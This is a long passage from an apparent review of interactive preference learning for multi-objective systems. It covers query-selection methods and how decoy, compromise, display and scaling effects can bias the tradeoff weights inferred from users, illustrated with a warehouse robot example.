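This is efficient, but it limits what the record can be used for. If the warehouse later installs Sprint, which is the better choice above a weight of 0.625, the old answers won't be enough to decide whether to use it. Ellis and colleagues try to handle such cases by letting the designer specify which differences between weights matter, for instance whether two weights rank behaviours in the same order in the setting where the robot will work. Their method gives a query a higher score when the guesses that remain after the answer agree in the ways the designer specified. They report improvements of up to 85 per cent over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to a new setting.

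### Asking while still learning what the policies do

In the examples so far, the learner already has every policy's scores. Multi-objective learners often have to discover the scores while they question the user. Much of this research uses multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a noisy reward. In the multi-objective version, each pick returns one reward per objective. For example, an arm could be a way of deploying ambulances, scored on response time, fuel use and driver stress.

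Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowe (2017) introduced interactive Thompson sampling for this setting. Thompson sampling draws a random guess from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The interactive version draws two guesses, each covering both the rewards of the arms and the user's weights. If the guesses imply different best arms, the learner asks the user to compare those arms; otherwise, it doesn't ask. In a warehouse with only Fast and Careful, guesses of 0.3 and 0.7 would prompt a question, while 0.6 and 0.9 would not. Like the regret rule, this method focuses questions on uncertainty that affects the decision, and it asks fewer questions as the guesses converge.

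The original algorithm assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the scores. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The Gaussian process gives each combination of scores an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty, and an answer about one combination also shifts the estimates for similar ones. The learner can therefore represent a user who insists on a minimum level of safety, which no value of w can do.

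A Gaussian process has no built-in assumption that more of every objective is better, so Roijers and colleagues remove dominated arms before drawing the two utility functions. They also wait to ask a question until the data show a statistically significant difference between the two arms, and they enforce a pause between questions to avoid tiring the user.

*Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth, 2016) imposes a similar restriction directly by requiring each option in a query to beat the other on at least one objective. Among the pairs that qualify, the learner picks the one whose difference in utility is most uncertain. The restriction rules out pairing two identical policies but still allows Fast to be paired with Brisk, because Fast is slightly quicker and Brisk is slightly safer.

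Zintgraf and colleagues, whose system also uses a Gaussian process, choose one new option at a time by expected improvement. This rule favours policies that might beat the best one found so far, because their estimated utility is either high or very uncertain. In the pairwise version, the winner of each comparison stays on screen, and the user compares it with the next option. The researchers also start by assuming that the user cares equally about all objectives. In simulations this assumption helped at first but hindered learning if kept too long, so they drop it after the first few queries.

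*Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) added planning about when to ask. The learner has a fixed number of pulls and a fixed number of questions. At each step it simulates many possible continuations to decide whether a pull or a question would help more in identifying the best arm. When it asks, it draws one guess about the user's weights and shows the user the two arms that rank highest under that guess. In the paper's tests, this method found the best arm more often than asking at regular intervals.

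### Planning ahead and inventing the options

All the scores in the warehouse table are greedy because they measure only a query's immediate effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, look several questions ahead. They value a question by the expected fall in the variance of the learner's beliefs. By that measure, asking about Fast and Careful would cut the variance of the three starting guesses by 29 per cent, and asking about Sprint and Careful would cut it by 45 per cent. The learner then builds a tree of possible questions and answers, simulates many paths through it, and asks the first question of the branch with the best average result. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use the same technique, Monte Carlo tree search, to choose moves.

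Wang and colleagues compared their method with six others on simulated decision makers, using problems with up to ten alternatives and five criteria. On average, their method left the least uncertainty about the user's preferences, and its lead mostly grew with the number of questions. Choosing questions at random did worst. Each simulated user had a true utility function from the start, so the learner constructed only its own model of that function, not the user's preferences.

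Other recent methods create the options that the user compares. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents the user as an ideal point, a position in the space of possible options, and assumes that the user prefers whichever option is closer to it. Unlike a weighted sum, an ideal point can describe someone whose favourite policy is in the middle of the range.

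They also change the response model. Under the common form with constant noise, answers become more reliable as the options move further apart, so the learner favours extreme comparisons. Nadagouda and colleagues think that people lose any common ground for comparison when options differ too much. In their model,

P(A over B) = Φ((d_B − d_A) / (σ × √(d_A² + d_B²)))

where d_A and d_B are the squared distances of the two options from the user's ideal point, σ sets the amount of noise, and Φ is an S-shaped curve like the logistic. The noise grows as the options get further from what the user wants, so very distant pairs become unreliable along with nearly identical ones.

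To maximize information gain under this model, the learner centres the pair on its current estimate of the ideal point, so the predicted odds are even. It places the two options a moderate distance apart along the direction in which it is most uncertain. The method learned faster than the alternatives with synthetic users and when tuning a simulated robot's controller. On a dataset of people's choices between text summaries, where it had to pick from existing pairs, it roughly matched an exhaustive search in much less time.

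In a system like the warehouse's, the learner centres its options on the estimate because comparisons near it are informative, but this also narrows what the user sees. If a user's first few answers favour speed, the estimate shifts towards speed and both of the next options shift with it.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends the basic loop to reward models with many parameters by compressing the parameters to a smaller set of directions.

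### How many questions does it save?

Adaptive selection can appear to save many questions. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) trains controllers from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It tests a controller trained on 20 adaptively chosen pairs against one trained on a full set of 280, a reduction of 93 per cent. Over 200 test cases, the two averaged 8.48 and 8.86 on one measure of their trajectories, and their largest control inputs averaged 1.10 and 1.00 on a normalized scale. When the system generated its own 20 pairs, the first measure rose to 9.55 and the control inputs were about 40 per cent smaller than with the full set, so the resulting controller was noticeably different. These results compare 20 pairs only with the full set, so they don't show how well 20 random pairs would have done.

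Dewancker and colleagues compared their adaptive method with random questions. They gave each method the same number of questions, 20 for two objectives and 30 for three, and had simulated users answer according to known utility functions. They then measured how closely the learned utility's ranking of 10,000 new options matched the true ranking. The adaptive method did better on all five nonlinear utilities, usually by a small margin, but random questions did better on three of the four weighted sums. For the sum f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃, the rank correlation was 0.85 with random questions and 0.78 with adaptive ones. These results are fairly rough, with only five runs per method, but they are a good reason not to assume that adaptivity always helps, especially since most systems use a weighted sum.

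Evidence from people is more limited. Bıyık and colleagues had both of their rules ask the same number of questions, so they measured the quality of the result, not how many questions were saved. The two traffic experts who tried Zintgraf and colleagues' system in Amsterdam were satisfied after 22 and 20 pairwise queries, although the 75 available settings could form 2,775 pairs. This shows the method is practical, but the experts didn't try a version with random queries for comparison.

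### A fixed weight and a context-free answer

These learners all rely on the response model to predict the answer, however they score a query. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as this model of the user. Roijers and colleagues state that the user's utility function does not depend on the values of the arms, so they can learn the two separately. Ellis and colleagues assume that, given the user's reward function, each answer is independent of the others. None of the formulas includes a term for what else was on screen or what the user saw before.

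The user's weight also has to stay stable. Wang and colleagues assume that preferences don't change during the procedure and leave changing preferences to future work. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) allows a user's preferences to fluctuate from round to round, but only around a fixed average. Reymond and colleagues include a small probability that an answer contradicts the user's weights, to cover mistakes or a change of preference, so their learner handles both in the same way.

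Because the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, their order does not affect the estimate. Suppose the warehouse system asks about Fast and Careful ten times, and the user picks Careful the first five times and Fast the last five. Starting from its three guesses, the learner would give w = 0.5 a probability of about 90 per cent. The result would be the same whether the user had been indifferent throughout or had moved from a weight of 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through, never holding 0.5.

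## How do the other options on screen change a choice?

Most of the learners described so far show two policies at a time, but some systems show three or more. The other options on screen can then change which of two policies a user prefers. Psychologists call such changes context effects, and the best-known ones depend on where an added option lies relative to the others.

### Adding a third policy

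A user with w = 0.5 values Fast (0.8 on speed, 0.3 on safety) and Careful (0.4 and 0.7) equally. The system then adds a third policy, Clumsy, which scores 0.7 and 0.2. Careful beats Clumsy only on safety, but Fast beats it on both objectives, so nobody who wants speed and safety has a reason to pick Clumsy over Fast. If adding Clumsy still makes people more likely to pick Fast, that is a decoy effect, also called the attraction effect.

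Suppose the third policy is instead Reckless, which scores 1.0 and 0.1. No other policy dominates it, and this user values all three equally. Fast is the middle option on both objectives. If that position makes the user more likely to choose Fast over Careful, the result is a compromise effect.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes picks mainly from the option it most resembles. Brisk, the near-copy of Fast with scores of 0.78 and 0.32, would take most of its picks from Fast, because people who lean towards speed would split between the two and people who lean towards safety would still pick Careful.

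Position effects can occur even when only two policies are on screen. A user with a left-right position effect picks the same policy more often when it appears on one side of the screen than on the other.

The logistic response model rules out the first three effects because it satisfies two axioms of choice. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. Regularity is weaker. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. For any option x in a set A that is part of a larger set B,

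P(x chosen from A) ≥ P(x chosen from B)

The table compares the model's predictions for the indifferent user, with b = 10, to the pattern each effect would produce. The shares for the similarity effect are illustrative.

| Policy added | Predicted shares: Fast, Careful, added policy | Pattern under the context effect | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50% | – | – |
| Clumsy | 42%, 42%, 16% | Fast rises above 50% | Both |
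| Reckless | 33%, 33%, 33% | Fast gains on Careful | Independence, and regularity if Fast rises above 50% |
| Brisk | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25%, 50%, 25% | Independence |

Neither axiom covers the order of the options. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists symmetry as a separate requirement, meaning that this order should make no difference.

### Beer, cars and batteries

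By the late 1970s, experiments had contradicted every general property of choice probabilities except regularity. Regularity had survived partly because researchers seldom tested sets with dominated options. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce had excluded such options from his theory of choice, and it seemed reasonable that people would discard them before choosing. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tested how a dominated option affects people's choices.

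In one experiment, 153 business students chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, each described by two attributes. One pair of beers cost $1.80 and $2.60 for a six-pack, with quality ratings of 50 and 70. Some students also saw a third beer, a decoy that was worse than one of the pair but not the other. Students chose the decoy only about 2 per cent of the time, but adding it increased the share of the option that dominated it in 18 of 24 comparisons, with an average increase of 9.2 percentage points across all 24.

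The size of the effect depended on how the decoy compared with the target. The average gain was 13 points when the decoy matched the target on the target's stronger attribute and was worse on its weaker one, as a $1.80 beer with a quality of 40 would be. The gain was 8 points when the decoy was worse on both attributes, and 4 when it was worse only on the stronger one. Clumsy is worse than Fast on both attributes, so a policy scoring 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety would be closer to the most effective design.

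The effect was much smaller within individuals. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share was 53 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when the decoys were present. Huber and colleagues suspect that students repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the decoy effect and predicted the compromise effect. In his main study, 372 students chose from sets of products, and different students saw different versions of each set. When the options were a $1.90 beer and a better, more expensive one, 31 per cent chose the $1.90 beer. Its share rose to 43 per cent when the set included a third beer that was clearly worse than it, and fell to 19 per cent when the third beer was clearly worse than the more expensive one. Products also gained an average of 17.5 percentage points when they were the middle option,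 and the gain was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases. For instance, 48 per cent chose a $299 television when it was the middle option, compared with 23 per cent otherwise.

Some of the added options were unavailable. Students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the description included a 10-hour battery that was out of stock, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour one. When it included an unavailable 16-hour battery, 40 per cent chose the 12-hour one.

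Simonson had first asked the students how much each attribute mattered to them, and he used their ratings to calculate a weighted sum for each product, much as a preference learner would. The weighted sum helped predict choices. But his estimates imply that, among students who didn't expect to defend their choices, dominating another option multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 with the sum held constant, and being the middle option multiplied them by about 1.9. The students' stated importance weights therefore left out much of what determined their choices.

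### Why an option nobody wants can matter

Simonson proposes that people who are unsure of their tradeoffs look for a reason to choose one option. People may disagree about whether speed matters more than safety, but anyone can see that Fast is better than Clumsy, so an undecided user can cite that as a reason to choose Fast. A middle option is also easy to defend, as a balance between two goals. If Simonson is right, both effects should be stronger in people who expect to justify their choices. He told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and promised the others confidentiality. The decoy effect was stronger in the first group, as he predicted, but the compromise effect was about the same in both, so his explanation is better supported for decoys than for compromises.

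Another explanation is that people compare options two at a time, one attribute at a time, and favour the option that wins most often. Without Clumsy, Fast and Careful each win one comparison. With Clumsy on screen, Fast wins three, because it is faster than both of the others and safer than Clumsy, while Careful wins two. Counting wins does not explain the compromise effect, though, because with Reckless on screen all three policies win two comparisons each. Some models therefore also assume that people weigh a shortfall more heavily than an equal advantage. This favours Fast, which is never more than 0.4 behind on speed or safety, while Careful is 0.6 slower than Reckless and Reckless is 0.6 less safe than Careful.

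Both accounts treat the added option as irrelevant to how good Fast is. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue that it can be relevant for someone who evaluates options imprecisely. They model a person who roughly calculates each option's value, notes which options are higher or lower on each attribute, and picks the option with the highest expected value given both kinds of evidence. A user who can't tell exactly how good Fast is, but can see that it beats another policy on every attribute, has a modest reason to think it is good.

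The researchers applied the model to gambles from an earlier experiment by Wedell. One pair offered an 83 per cent chance of $12 or a 67 per cent chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78 per cent chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62 per cent chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In about 20 per cent of matched problems, people switched to whichever gamble was better than the decoy. The model reproduced this pattern, and it also showed no effect when both gambles offered more money than the decoy, as in the experiment. The reversals disappeared when the calculation had no noise. In further simulations, the same assumptions produced compromise effects. A simulated person who used the comparisons between attributes also earned more, on average, than one who relied on noisy calculation alone.

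This makes context effects look less like a defect in the user, but they can still cause problems for a learner. The model assumes that the options are drawn from an environment whose general pattern the person knows, and an adaptive learner's selections don't fit that assumption. The model also predicts a much smaller decoy effect when high scores on one attribute almost always come with low scores on the other, as they do along a Pareto front. If the model is right, users who understand that the policies come from such a front should pay less attention to a decoy.

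### Failures and reversals

The decoy effect has been hard to reproduce, despite its place in textbooks. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts across 23 product classes and obtained only 11 reliable effects. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found the effect with numerical attributes but not with more realistic presentations, so it may not occur when a system shows videos of its policies.

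Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many failed studies had not created the conditions the effect needs. They expected a weak effect if people already strongly prefer one of the two main options, have trouble seeing that one option dominates another, or differ widely in how they weigh the attributes. A strong liking or dislike for the decoy itself can also interfere. This is a sensible account, but Trendl and colleagues avoided all of these problems in a 2021 study of film choices and still found no effect, which suggests it is not a complete answer.

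In other experiments, adding a decoy had the opposite effect and drove people to the competitor. Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling reported this repulsion effect in 2018, when people judged which of three rectangles was largest. It was strongest when the decoy closely resembled the target, and became an ordinary decoy effect as the two became less similar. In *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) showed that repulsion isn't confined to judgements of size. They found it when 55 people chose between gambles whose payoffs appeared as partly filled bars, though it was weaker in people who made more comparisons within a single attribute.

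Repulsion can also occur with plain numbers. In *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* (2024), Banerjee, Hayes and colleagues gave 1,643 online participants a choice of backpacks, grills or music players with ratings out of 100. In one version, the target scored 100 and 30, the competitor 90 and 40, and the decoy 100 and 10. Adding the decoy increased the competitor's share by 9 points in that version and by 5 to 18 points across all five. The researchers think that when every option is excellent on one attribute, people ignore that attribute and choose based on the other. A warehouse learner that had already narrowed its search to very fast policies could create the same situation, and a decoy meant to resemble Fast might then push users towards safety.

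Rath and colleagues (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, offer a way to reconcile some of the conflicting results. They argue that a decoy works only if people can tell it is worse than the target more easily than they can tell it is worse than the competitor. Rectangles are a poor test because the target and competitor are both larger than the decoy, and participants judge only area. The researchers designed star-like shapes for which this difference in difficulty was greater. When 61 students judged pairs of stars, they were 18 percentage points more accurate at comparing the target with the decoy than the competitor with the decoy. For rectangles the difference was 8.5 points.

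They then showed all three shapes at once, in a triangle. When people chose either the target or the competitor, they chose the target 53.7 per cent of the time with stars and 50.0 per cent with rectangles, where 50 per cent means no effect. The rectangle result did not replicate the 2018 reversal, and the researchers' reanalysis of the 2022 study's data showed no clear effect in either direction. Their account fits the star and rectangle results well, though the decoy effect of 3.7 points for stars is small. It doesn't explain why Banerjee and colleagues found repulsion with numbers that make dominance easy to see.

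In the same work, Rath and colleagues had 42 students compare pairs of rectangles and rate the difficulty. Students found pairs easier to compare when they were placed side by side than when they were placed diagonally. Placement also changed how much easier the target–decoy comparison felt than the competitor–decoy one. The arrangement of three policies on screen could therefore strengthen or weaken a decoy effect without changing any scores. These results do not show that users prefer whatever is on the left.

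Outside the laboratory, the decoy effect appears to be small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They compared pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, and inferred what else was on the shelf from other purchases in the same shop that day. Preference shifted by roughly 1 per cent towards a wine that was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the surrounding bottles. The shift was much weaker among frequent wine buyers. Because nobody assigned wines to shelves at random, the estimate could partly reflect other differences between shops, a bias that a large sample doesn't remove.

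The most relevant evidence for preference learners comes from choices between unfamiliar options described by a few numbers, because many systems present policies this way. Decoy effects are plausible in such choices, but they could go in either direction. The failed replications tested only decoy effects, so they are not direct evidence against the compromise effect.

### What a Pareto filter removes

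A learner such as Milani and colleagues' discards dominated policies before it selects a query. If its scores are right, it would never show Clumsy or any other strictly dominated decoy. But it could still show a policy that is nearly dominated. A policy that scored 0.82 on speed and 0.1 on safety would be slightly faster than Fast and much less safe. Its small advantage in speed would make it Pareto-optimal, but only a user who put a weight above about 0.91 on speed would prefer it to Fast. According to Simonson, Huber and Puto found in 1983 that a clearly inferior option could attract choices to a neighbour even when the neighbour did not strictly dominate it.

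Strict decoys can also reach the user when a system asks questions during training. A half-trained policy may be both slower and less safe than another candidate, and the system may not detect this if it has estimated the scores from only a few trial runs. A user watching the two robots might notice the difference before the learner detects it. Systems that show candidates without filtering them first have no protection against strict decoys.

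To see what a decoy could do to the record, we can add a context push, c, to the response model. It is the amount of utility by which the context favours Fast over Careful:

P(Fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (gap + c)))

Suppose that with Clumsy on screen, the indifferent user picks Fast 59 per cent of the time instead of 50, about the average effect in the 1982 experiment, and picks Careful the rest of the time. If b = 10, c is then 0.036. If the learner treats each answer as a comparison between Fast and Careful and leaves out c, it will eventually record a weight of about 0.55 for a user whose weight is 0.5.

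Filtering does not prevent compromise effects. With two objectives, any three distinct Pareto-optimal policies have a middle one, because ranking them by speed reverses their ranking by safety. The third policy determines which one is in the middle. Adding Reckless to Fast and Careful puts Fast in the middle, while adding a policy that scores 0.2 on speed and 0.9 on safety puts Careful there.

Even a strong compromise effect may change w only slightly. Suppose the user picks Fast half the time, and Careful and Reckless a quarter of the time each. A learner that used only the picks of Fast and Careful would record a weight of about 0.59. A learner that fitted the logistic model to all three would record about 0.51, because Fast gained picks equally from Careful, which is safer, and Reckless, which is faster. The error would be larger if the middle option gained mostly at the expense of one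 side.

The similarity effect can do more damage. Suppose the system shows Fast, Brisk and Careful, and an indifferent user picks Careful half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The logistic model predicts that such a user would pick all three equally often. Fitting it to these choices would lower the estimate to about 0.41, and the warehouse would run Careful. The error comes from the response model, which treats Fast and Brisk as distinct options even though they are nearly identical.

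More data would not solve these problems if the learner scores every option separately. Pfannschmidt and colleagues define a choice function as context-dependent if one set leads to choosing x and rejecting y, while another set containing both leads to the reverse. No function that gives each option a fixed score can do that. One of their alternatives adds a term for the company an option keeps:

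U(x, C) = U₀(x) + average over y in C of U₁(x, y)

Here C is the set of other options on screen, U₀ is the value of x by itself, and U₁ is how much the presence of y adds to that value. A learner could use such a model to represent Clumsy's effect on Fast, but it would have to learn many more quantities from the user's answers.

The simplest protection is a pairwise query, which shows only two policies and so has no third option to act as a decoy, form a compromise or split the vote. But an interface that also displays the robot's current policy for reference adds a third option, and Simonson's out-of-stock batteries suggest that it could affect the choice even if the user can't select it. The same would apply to showing an ideal policy that the system can't deliver, which Zintgraf and colleagues deliberately avoid doing.

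Showing options in pairs also leaves position effects in place. If the system randomly assigns each policy to the left or right, a user's steady preference for one side favours neither policy in the long run, but it still makes the answers less informative. A fixed arrangement is riskier. Zintgraf and colleagues keep the winner on screen, and if it always stayed on the side the user tended to favour, it would have an advantage in every later round.

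## How does the display of policies alter stated tradeoffs?

Restricting a query to two policies removes the third option, but the designer still has to decide how to present the two. The warehouse system could print their scores, draw the scores as bars or play clips of the robot at work. It could show the clips together or one after the other, and ask which policy the manager prefers or which makes better decisions. If a display makes speed more vivid or safety easier to judge, the learner will attribute the effect to w.

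### Numbers, charts and clips

The control groups in *The Limits of Attraction*, which tested decoys, provide some useful evidence on how display affects choices. In one experiment, people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $12 and a 28 per cent chance of $33. Some read the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. Without a decoy, 21 per cent of those who read percentages chose the riskier gamble, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw wheels. In a similar experiment with larger prizes, the shares were 14 and 24 per cent. Each group had between 129 and 198 people, so chance would rarely produce such a difference twice. Misreading the wheels is also unlikely to explain it, because other participants estimated the chances from them quite accurately.

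If changing the display affected the warehouse manager's choices as strongly, an indifferent manager would pick Fast about 66 per cent of the time instead of 50. The learner, with b = 10, would then record a weight of about 0.58.

Pictures don't always shift choices in the same direction. The same researchers asked people to choose between a $503 television and a $350 one with a poorer picture, and showed picture quality as either a rating or a sample image. The images raised the cheaper set's share from 33 to 53 per cent in one experiment but lowered it from 29 to 24 per cent in a much larger online survey, where many people may have clicked at random. Asking for numbers can also change choices. Among people who saw probability wheels, 71 per cent chose the safer gamble if they estimated the chances before choosing, compared with 62 per cent if they estimated them afterwards. A system might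 therefore get a different choice from the manager if it first asked for a safety rating of each clip.

The display also affects whether a decoy works. *The Limits of Attraction* covers 38 studies. Decoys significantly increased the target's share in four of five comparisons that gave every attribute as a number, and in two of five that added pictures or descriptions to the numbers. They did so in none of the 27 studies in which people saw or experienced at least one attribute directly, for example by tasting a drink.

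Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, think the important distinction is between visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as the size of a bottle, and those they don't, such as its colour. In their first experiment, 1,456 people chose between a full large bottle of olive oil and a full small one. Adding a partly full large bottle increased the share choosing the full large one from 43 to 70 per cent. Adding a partly full small bottle increased the share choosing the full small one from 58 to 80 per cent. Such decoys also worked for seats on a plan of an auditorium and for photo prints that differed in size and sharpness. With attributes that people don't perceive as amounts, the effect reversed. Adding a badly spaced version of one logo reduced that logo's share from 55 to 46 per cent.

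This explanation fits the experiments with flavours and colours better than those with wheels. Decoys had no effect in the wheel experiments, even though the shaded part of a wheel is an amount. Decoys also had no effect when people judged the picture quality of televisions from sample images, but they did when people compared the picture quality of photo prints. Brendl and colleagues acknowledge that visible amounts are neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

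Scatterplots are a natural way to show a Pareto front, with one objective on each axis. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) had 305 people choose a gym based on ratings for cleanliness and variety of machines. On a scatterplot, a decoy raised the cleaner gym's share by 18 percentage points, and a different decoy raised the more varied gym's share by 3. In a table, the cleaner gym's share fell by 6 points and the more varied gym's rose by 20. Only the 18-point and 20-point rises were statistically reliable, so the experiment can't show whether scatterplots make decoys stronger or weaker, but it does show that plotting the options isn't enough to remove the effect. The effect also appeared in a second experiment with about 20 options on the plot. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, a follow-up by Dimara, Bailly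 and colleagues, found that highlighting the superior options weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

This matters for a system that filters its queries but also plots every policy it has trained, because the plot would show the user the dominated policies that the filter had removed. The effect of clips is harder to predict, since none of these experiments used them to show policies. A viewer can see a quantity such as a robot's speed, but might judge its safety from the style of its movements, such as how jerkily it turns.

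### One policy at a time

Some systems ask users to score policies individually. A paired query can come close to this if the system plays two long clips one after the other. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports reversals like the one for the two programming applicants, whose salary offers depended on whether people saw one or both. Hsee asked 116 students how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

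Hsee attributes this to how easily people can judge each attribute without a comparison. A torn cover is obviously bad, but 10,000 entries, like 10 YT programs, could be a lot or a little. The cover therefore counts for more when people see one dictionary, and the entries count for more when they can compare two. The effect can be strong enough that people value a larger amount of a good thing less than a smaller amount. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, even though the larger set included the same 24. This happened only when people saw the sets separately. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies in which preferences reversed between joint and separate evaluation, and explained the reversals in the same way.

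In the warehouse, a manager who watched one clip might not know whether moving 60 parcels an hour was good, but would recognize a near miss with a worker as bad. Safety would then carry more weight in individual scores than in side-by-side comparisons, and the learner would record a lower w. If the system instead reported safety as incidents per million hours, safety could become the harder objective to judge, and the bias might reverse.

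### Units and ranges

Whether people can judge an attribute on its own depends partly on what the designer tells them about it. In another of Hsee's experiments, 98 students priced televisions, some seeing two sets and others only one. One set scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. When the students knew only that higher numbers were better, both groups offered more for the clearer set, although the difference was not significant among those who saw a single television. Telling students that the warranty figure was in months created a reversal, in which those who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer one but those who saw only one tended to offer more for the longer warranty.

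In an experiment with 202 students, stating the range of sound distortion among CD players changed which of two players received higher offers when each student saw only one. One player had 0.003 per cent distortion and held 5 discs, while the other had 0.01 per cent and held 20. Without the range, students who saw both players offered more for the one with less distortion, but students who saw only one offered more if it was the one with greater capacity. Students who were also told that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent offered more for the player with less distortion, whether they saw one or both.

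Telling users the range of each objective seems sensible, but the designer has to choose which range to show. It could cover the policies in the current query, all the policies the system has trained, or everything a robot could do. A wider range can make the same difference look smaller. In an example from *The Limits of Attraction*, a tepid bucket of water and a warm one seem more alike to someone who has just felt a hot one.

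### Stretching the safety axis

Suppose the warehouse system shows speed and safety as bars on axes that both run from 0 to 1. Fast and Careful differ by 0.4 on each objective, so the difference fills 40 per cent of each axis. A designer redraws the safety axis to run from 0.2 to 0.8. The scores are unchanged, but the difference in safety now fills two-thirds of its axis.

Take a manager who cares equally about the two objectives and judges each difference by how much of the axis it fills. The gap in favour of Fast, as it appears to this manager, is now

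0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.67 = −0.13

With b = 10, the manager would pick Fast 21 per cent of the time instead of 50. A learner that still uses the original scores would solve 0.8(w − 0.5) = −0.13 and record a weight of 0.33. This is an extreme case, because people can read the numbers on an axis, but even if the manager responded to only half of the stretch, the learner would record about 0.42 and the warehouse would run Careful.

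The learner's internal scale also affects w. Suppose the designer leaves the display alone but rescales the safety scores inside the learner so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes 1. The policies then differ in safety by 0.67. If a manager picks each policy half the time, w must satisfy 0.4w = 0.67(1 − w), so w is 0.625. The table shows what happens when the designer changes the display, the learner's scale, or both.

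| Safety axis on screen | Safety range in the learner | Picks of Fast | Recorded weight on speed | Policy the learner favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 21% | 0.33 | Careful |
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 50% | 0.625 | Neither |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 21% | 0.50 | Careful |

Changing only the learner's scale does no harm if the learner keeps using that scale, since it still treats the two policies as equally good. But someone may mistake 0.625 for evidence that the manager cares more about speed, or wrongly apply it to the original scores. Changing both is harder to notice because the recorded weight stays at 0.50, even though the warehouse now runs Careful. To find out whether a display has affected users, designers should compare the policies the learner recommends, or convert the weights to a common scale before comparing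 them.

An adaptive system could change the scale repeatedly without anyone deciding to, because much charting software fits its axes to the data on screen. If the learner had narrowed its search to policies with safety scores between 0.2 and 0.35, a difference of 0.15 would fill the whole axis.

### Splitting one objective into several

Designers also decide how many objectives to show. Suppose the system replaces safety with two scores, one for avoiding collisions and one for keeping loads intact, and that Fast scores 0.3 on both while Careful scores 0.7 on both. One explanation of the decoy effect is that people count how many comparisons each option wins. A manager who did that would now see two wins for Careful and one for Fast, even though the robots have not changed. Decision analysts use the term splitting bias for the tendency to give an objective more total weight after dividing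 it into parts.

Splitting an objective can also change the learner's estimate before the user has answered anything. Zintgraf and colleagues start with equal weights, so speed would get a weight of one half if the objectives were speed and safety. Splitting safety into collisions and loads lowers that weight to one third, and the system starts out favouring Careful.

The number of levels on a scale may have a similar effect. *The Limits of Attraction* cites 1981 work by Currim, Weinberg and Wittink on the tendency to give an attribute more weight when the options divide it into more levels. If this tendency applies here, users could give safety more weight just because the policies they see have many different levels of it.

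### Comparing, ranking and sorting

A learner can also present the same policies in different query formats. In 2018, Zintgraf and colleagues compared their pairwise queries with two other formats. In ranking, the user places each new option in an ordered list. In clustering, the user picks the single best option and sorts the rest into good and bad. With simulated users, ranking generally led to the best choices because it gives the learner comparisons among all the options.

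The researchers then recruited 50 people online to choose among job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. Participants had one minute each for pairwise, ranking and clustering queries. They answered about 15 pairwise queries in that time, or 8 to 10 of either other type, and the three formats led to similarly good choices. Most people preferred ranking and disliked clustering, although they were most likely to feel that the system understood them when it used pairs.

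Participants in this study answered on behalf of a person described to them, so that the researchers could score their choices against a known utility function. The study therefore can't show whether the format affects what people want for themselves. The trial with two Amsterdam traffic experts, though very small, is more informative on that point because they used their own judgement. Both experts tried pairs and rankings. They chose the same traffic setting when using rankings but different ones when using pairs, so at least one expert's choice changed with the format. Both preferred ranking, which took them 8 and 12 queries, about half as many as pairs. Ranking didn't clearly save time, since each expert spent longer on whichever format came first.

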